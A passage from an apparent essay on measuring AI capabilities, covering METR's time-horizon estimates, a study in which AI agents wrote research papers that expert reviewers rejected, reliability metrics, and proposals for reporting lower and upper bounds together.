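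In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

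### Two research papers by agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) found a similar split between engineering and judgement. The study is part of CRUX, the project whose agent published an iPhone app. The team took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the original paper, and then some of the original authors reviewed the agent's work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

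One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tabular data, no longer resemble the data it started with. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model fees, additional money for GPUs and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. People stepped in three times: to patch a bug in OpenClaw, to give the agents another 24 hours, and to ask for a more readable draft.

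The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas, and found a few minor results interesting. They objected to the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement about what is publishable | The agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data |
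| Uncreative responses to problems | When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims |
| Too little backtracking | One agent dropped all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no good detector could exist |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent |
| Drifting from instructions | Both papers ran past the nine-page limit |

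The successes and failures came from the same runs, so differences in model, budget or scaffold can't explain the contrast. Reporting only the successes or only the failures would have misled people. Before seeing any results, the team asked twelve of its collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. A reader who heard only about the rejections might have kept that belief.

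Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents could write an acceptable paper. With no successes in two attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 78%. The scores and logs are more informative than the count, because neither paper was close to acceptance and both failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It found a better dataset than Opus had, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and repeated nearly all the other mistakes.

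The study doesn't establish an upper bound. Earlier trial runs without reasoning had produced much worse papers, so better elicitation had already helped once. A bug in OpenClaw forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other agent five times. The team couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic deliberately limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core researchers were also publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They disclosed this. They also released the reviews, and the logs of the project whose original paper was already public, so outsiders can check part of their interpretation.

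### Objections to pairing

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic had removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Even at the low end of that range, a reported limit may be out of date within months.

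If a claim names the model and the date, it doesn't become false when a better model appears. Someone testing a new model can also start with the tasks the old one failed and skip the ones it had mastered. The claim can still mislead readers who forget the date. A newer model can usually do what its predecessor did and may also succeed where the predecessor failed, so old bounds tend to understate what current models can do. Publishers should therefore say when they plan to repeat the test.

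The difficulty of proving upper bounds is more serious. Testers can partly avoid it by reporting a reliability limit, or by restricting the upper bound to a stated set of methods, as Clymer's red-team argument does. They can also say that they have no upper bound, as METR did for Opus 4.5, which at least stops readers from assuming one. That is good enough for a company choosing a coding assistant, but a government worried about an attack that only has to succeed once needs the upper bound itself, which pairing the bounds can't supply.

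Critics can also object that the two bounds often measure different things. A best-case result may come from one long project with human help, while the limit comes from hundreds of short tasks with automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a success in one field is weak evidence of the limit in another. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal OpenAI and Google data to argue that extrapolating METR's horizons greatly overestimates the length of task AI can handle in real research. A weakness of that comparison is that staff choose which jobs to give an agent and may avoid the ones they expect it to do badly.

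Requiring the same model, tasks and budget rules out most false pairs of bounds, but not all. In the CRUX study, agents succeeded at engineering and failed at research judgement. These results are useful, but they concern two parts of the same project, so a reader who treated them as a lower and an upper bound on one skill would misunderstand both. When testers can't measure both bounds on the same tasks, they should publish two separate claims.

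Reporting both figures takes the least extra work when the same runs can provide both. METR gets its 50% and 80% time horizons from one set of about 1,000 runs, six per task. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and reading a second horizon off the curve adds almost no time.

Long projects are harder to evaluate. The CRUX team spent over a hundred hours reading logs, according to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended*, and each paper also needed an expert reviewer. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure. At $3,000 per attempt, the model fees alone would be $900,000. Testers can often afford only one well-documented run of such a task, and they should state in their report that it doesn't measure reliability.

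### Ways to report the pair

A success curve contains more information than any single horizon. Nguyen and Fithian recommend showing the predicted success rate at each task length, so that readers can find the horizon for the reliability they need. Plotting one such curve for each token budget would also show how the success rate changes with more computation. These charts require a meaningful scale of task difficulty, and there is no obvious one for open-ended research.

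Reliability metrics suit tasks that have no such scale. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define twelve of them in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, by which they mean how often an agent breaks the rules and how much harm results. Their measure of consistent outcomes is

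C_out = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task.

An agent that always solves six of ten tasks and always fails the other four has an average accuracy of 60% and a consistency of 1. An agent that solves each task in three runs out of five has the same average but a consistency of 0.04. An agent that fails every task also has a consistency of 1, so consistency is useful only when reported with accuracy.

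Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Accuracy improved a lot, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely. On GAIA, though, they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which users need in order to know when to check. Each benchmark was run with only one scaffold, so the results might change with others.

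Agents that act on outside systems may need further measures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, roughly whether people can undo an agent's mistakes and keep control of it.

A skill profile gives each skill its own best result and limit. For the CRUX agents, it would record strong engineering, reasonable first ideas and poor judgement about evidence. An overall score of 1 or 2 out of 6 hides the strong engineering. Profiles suit models because their skills are so uneven. But each added skill is another chance for a success or failure that is due to luck, and people have to decide where one skill ends and the next begins. The CRUX collaborators, for example, couldn't agree whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions.

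Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting the test settings that shape a result. It is meant for studies that try an off-the-shelf model on a practical task, which existing guidelines for clinical research don't cover. They want journals to enforce the checklist and funders to make it a condition of grants. It would have helped with the thousands of papers in their audit that left out the date or the reasoning setting. But a checklist can't supply a bound that nobody measured or, as they acknowledge, show whether an unreported setting would have changed the outcome.

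In *LLM Capability Limits*, Liu (2026) proposes a way to measure how much is still unknown about what a system can do within a fixed budget. An inner envelope contains the behaviour that evaluators have already elicited, and an outer envelope contains everything their tests haven't ruled out. For a single task, the envelopes are a lower and an upper bound. If the best method found succeeds 62% of the time and a sound argument caps success at 70%, further searching can gain at most 8 percentage points. Liu extends this to many tasks and proves that a small gap between the envelopes also limits the error in predicting performance on untested tasks built from the same situations and actions. Evaluators could therefore stop once the gap is small enough.

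The outer envelope is hard to draw because Liu's method assumes that, for each test, the evaluator has found a strategy within a known distance of the best one the system could use. Meeting that assumption is the elicitation problem again, which the theorem doesn't solve. The method can also require far too many tests. For only ten yes-or-no questions and an allowed gap of 0.1 on Liu's scale, the formula that guarantees success calls for up to about 4 × 10²². A well-chosen set of tests might be far smaller, but Liu also proves that the worst-case minimum rises steeply as the allowed gap shrinks.

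Open-ended work is even harder to bound. If the tested cases make up 90% of what a system will meet in use, Liu's worst-case error is 5 percentage points. If no case repeats, the error stays at 50 points however many tests the evaluator runs. This result assumes nothing about how similar cases relate to each other. Models usually do about equally well on similar questions, and evaluators rely on that whenever they generalise from a test. A report should state that assumption, since the outer bound depends on it.

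Most evaluators will have to settle for a less formal claim. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR published enough to write one. Besides the two horizons, it gave a judgement about the other side. From using the model and looking at its other results, METR said it would be surprised if the true 50% horizon turned out to be 20 hours or more. A sentence with both bounds and their conditions could read:

*On software tasks like the 170 in METR's suite of December 2025, run in METR's scaffold and within its token limits, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of at least 1 hour 49 minutes (the low end of a 95% interval around 4 hours 49 minutes) and an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes; METR thought a 50% horizon of 20 hours or more unlikely, but its tests could not rule one out, and a better scaffold or a larger budget might raise all of these figures.*
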